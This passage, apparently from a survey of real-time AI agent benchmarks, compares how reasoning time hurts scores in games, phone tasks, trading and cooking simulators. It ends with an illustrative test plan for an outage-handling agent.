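Tang and colleagues classified 2,326 failures from their real-time runs. In 19 per cent, the model reasoned for too long. In one game of the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, but kept rechecking coordinates until 12.5 seconds had passed. In another 9 per cent, the model failed to track a change. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol closed bookings for a cancelled cruise, an update reopened them, and the model moved on although it had received the updated screen. A further 13 per cent came from acting when the task required waiting, or the reverse.

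The remaining 59 per cent had other causes, such as clicking the wrong place or running out of time for no clear reason. These shares are approximate. GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the models under test, assigned one main cause to each failure.

### When the world moves in other benchmarks

Benchmarks that mention time do not all measure the cost of thinking.

| Benchmark | While the model thinks |
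|---|---|
| Gaia2, time tasks | The simulated phone's clock runs |
| *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, trading | The price the agent gets becomes worse |
| *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, fighting game | The fight continues |
| VideoGameBench | The game runs, or pauses in the Lite version |
| Robotouille | Nothing changes; food cooks only between actions |

The phone in Gaia2 has 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. In a typical time task, the agent has to message some colleagues, then order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. Froger and colleagues wrote 160 such tasks, each lasting at most five minutes. Where timing matters, an action counts only if it is no more than five seconds early or 25 seconds late.

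Longer reasoning made GPT-5 better at ordinary tasks with many steps and worse at timed ones:

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Ordinary tasks | Time tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When the researchers stopped counting response time, the high setting's score on time tasks rose from zero to 34.4 per cent, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1 to 26.7 per cent. Some tasks also need several actions at almost the same moment. The test's program ran one action at a time and could not always do this, so some failures were not caused by the model.

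Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied much shorter delays in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, using Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Their trading test replays one day's prices for two shares and gives quicker agents better prices. The largest model did best, gaining 26.5 per cent with a response time of 713 milliseconds. A model half its size responded in 394 milliseconds and lost 12.9 per cent. In the fighting game Street Fighter, the 3-billion-parameter model played best, responding in 195 milliseconds, while the fastest model, at 142 milliseconds, did badly. The game accepts an action only about every 200 milliseconds, so responding faster gains nothing. A 26.5 per cent return in one day suggests that profit is easier to make on the simulated exchange than on a real one, but the ordering makes sense because a bad trade loses money even when it is made quickly.

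*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) had models play complete video games from the 1990s using only the screen image. The best scores were 0.48 per cent in real time and 1.6 per cent in the Lite version, which pauses the game while the model thinks. The whole difference could come from the number of games, because the real-time score averages ten games and the Lite test set has only three. The best models in real time reached one checkpoint, worth 4.8 per cent of *Kirby's Dream Land*, which averages to 0.48 per cent over ten games and would average to 1.6 per cent over three. Tasks this hard show little about how much slow thinking hurts performance, because the models fail whether or not the game pauses.

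Robotouille is a cooking simulator that measures delays in steps. A burger patty takes several steps to cook, and an efficient agent cuts the lettuce in the meantime. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) compared open-loop agents with a closed-loop one. With GPT-4o, the closed-loop agent completed 47 per cent of the tasks without cooking delays, and the better open-loop agent completed 14 per cent. On tasks with delays, they completed 11 and 1 per cent respectively.

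The kitchen does not change while the agent reasons, so the closed-loop agent probably won by catching its own mistakes. Newer models do better, but they still complete more tasks with a closed loop than with a single plan. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on tasks with delays, Qwen3-235B completed none when following a single plan and 31 per cent with the same kind of closed loop. A more elaborate closed-loop planner reached 82 per cent. These agents had a looser limit on the number of steps, so their scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's.

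### Whether longer thinking hurts newer models

Several teams have tested late-2026 models under a clock. *Realtime-Bench* ran nine models in real time at both low and high reasoning effort. Six scored 3 to 7 points lower at high effort. The other three scored higher by about one point at most, which could easily be chance. *Realtime-Bench* also tested six models with the clock paused, and all six did better at high effort.

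A stronger model can still do better despite being slower. GPT-6 Astra took three to four seconds per decision and had the highest success rate, about 43 per cent. Jev took half a second and succeeded 12 per cent of the time, although it attempted only the web tasks. Jev did better than a reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in Pan and colleagues' games, but there Sol needed 19 seconds per decision and the snake moved every two-thirds of a second. Speed matters most when the world changes several times during a single decision.

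*StreamDecisionBench* (2026) separates the time an agent loses to slow responses from the time it loses to bad decisions. Jev's timed score was 9 points higher than that of OpenAI's Astra model at low effort, although its untimed accuracy was 37.5 points lower. Turning off reasoning in OpenAI's Luna saved about a second per response but lowered its accuracy by 46 points, and its timed score fell. Terra, another OpenAI model, stayed accurate enough without reasoning that its timed score rose.

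People have different weaknesses from agents. In *Realtime-Bench*, volunteers succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts at the games, against 32 per cent for the best agent. On the web tasks, they succeeded in 7 per cent, against 52 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because many volunteers were still working out unfamiliar rules.

### A test plan for an outage agent

Suppose an agent handles outages at an online shop with 20 servers. A reasoning model takes about 40 seconds to diagnose a fault and choose a repair. A fast program checks the load every second, and its default action is to turn away enough new requests to stop the backlog growing. Without it, the backlog would double every 20 seconds and quadruple before the model chose a repair.

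All the numbers in this plan are illustrative. A real team should take the rates of change from its records of past outages.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Clock | 70 tokens per simulated second, plus the time tools take |
| Relevant changes | One every 10 minutes, 2 minutes or 30 seconds on average |
| Difficulty | One fault, two faults, or one fault with a misleading alarm |
| Agents | The full agent, the fast program alone, and the reasoning model alone |
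| Runs | 100 per agent for each of the nine combinations, up to 15 minutes each |
| Paused comparison | 100 runs of the full agent at each difficulty, with a change every 2 minutes |

A relevant change might be another server failing or a colleague restarting one by hand. If changes arrive at random, a diagnosis that takes 40 seconds is still valid when it finishes 94 per cent of the time at the slowest rate, 72 per cent at the middle rate and 26 per cent at the fastest. Every agent should face the same sequences of changes, so that none gets an easier set of outages.

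The plan comes to 3,000 runs, which would take at most 15 hours if 50 run at once at normal speed. One decision in 20 should take two minutes instead of 40 seconds. In 50 extra runs, the reasoning model should stop responding after the first minute. A final 100 runs should use real time and the real network, at the middle rate of change.

The full agent passes if it meets all of these criteria:

- The shop recovers within ten minutes in at least 90 of every 100 runs at the two slower rates of change, and in 75 at the fastest.
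- The agent makes no irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only good copy of a database, in any of its 900 main runs.
- At least 90 per cent of repairs rely on an observation less than a minute old.
- When a change has made a repair wrong, a check just before the action stops it at least 95 per cent of the time.
- The agent reverses its own repair without new evidence in no more than 5 runs in 100.
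- The safety layer blocks no more than 5 per cent of proposed actions, and at least half of those it blocks would have done harm.
- At the middle rate, the full agent recovers the shop at least 10 percentage points more often than either part alone.
- When the reasoning model stops responding, the fast program keeps the backlog under control in all 50 runs.

If an agent recovers in 90 of 100 runs, its true recovery rate is between about 83 and 94 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A team that needs to be confident of a true rate of at least 90 per cent should require about 96 recoveries in 100 runs. If an agent completes 900 runs without an irreversible mistake, its average rate of such mistakes is probably below one in 300. That may still be too high for an agent that can delete a database, so the safety layer should make that deletion impossible.

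The comparisons help the team decide what to fix. If the agent recovers the shop when the world pauses but not when changes come every 30 seconds, the team should shorten the reasoning or give the fast program more of the work. If the agent fails in both cases, its diagnosis is poor. If the fast program does as well alone, the team can leave out the reasoning model until outages occur that need one.
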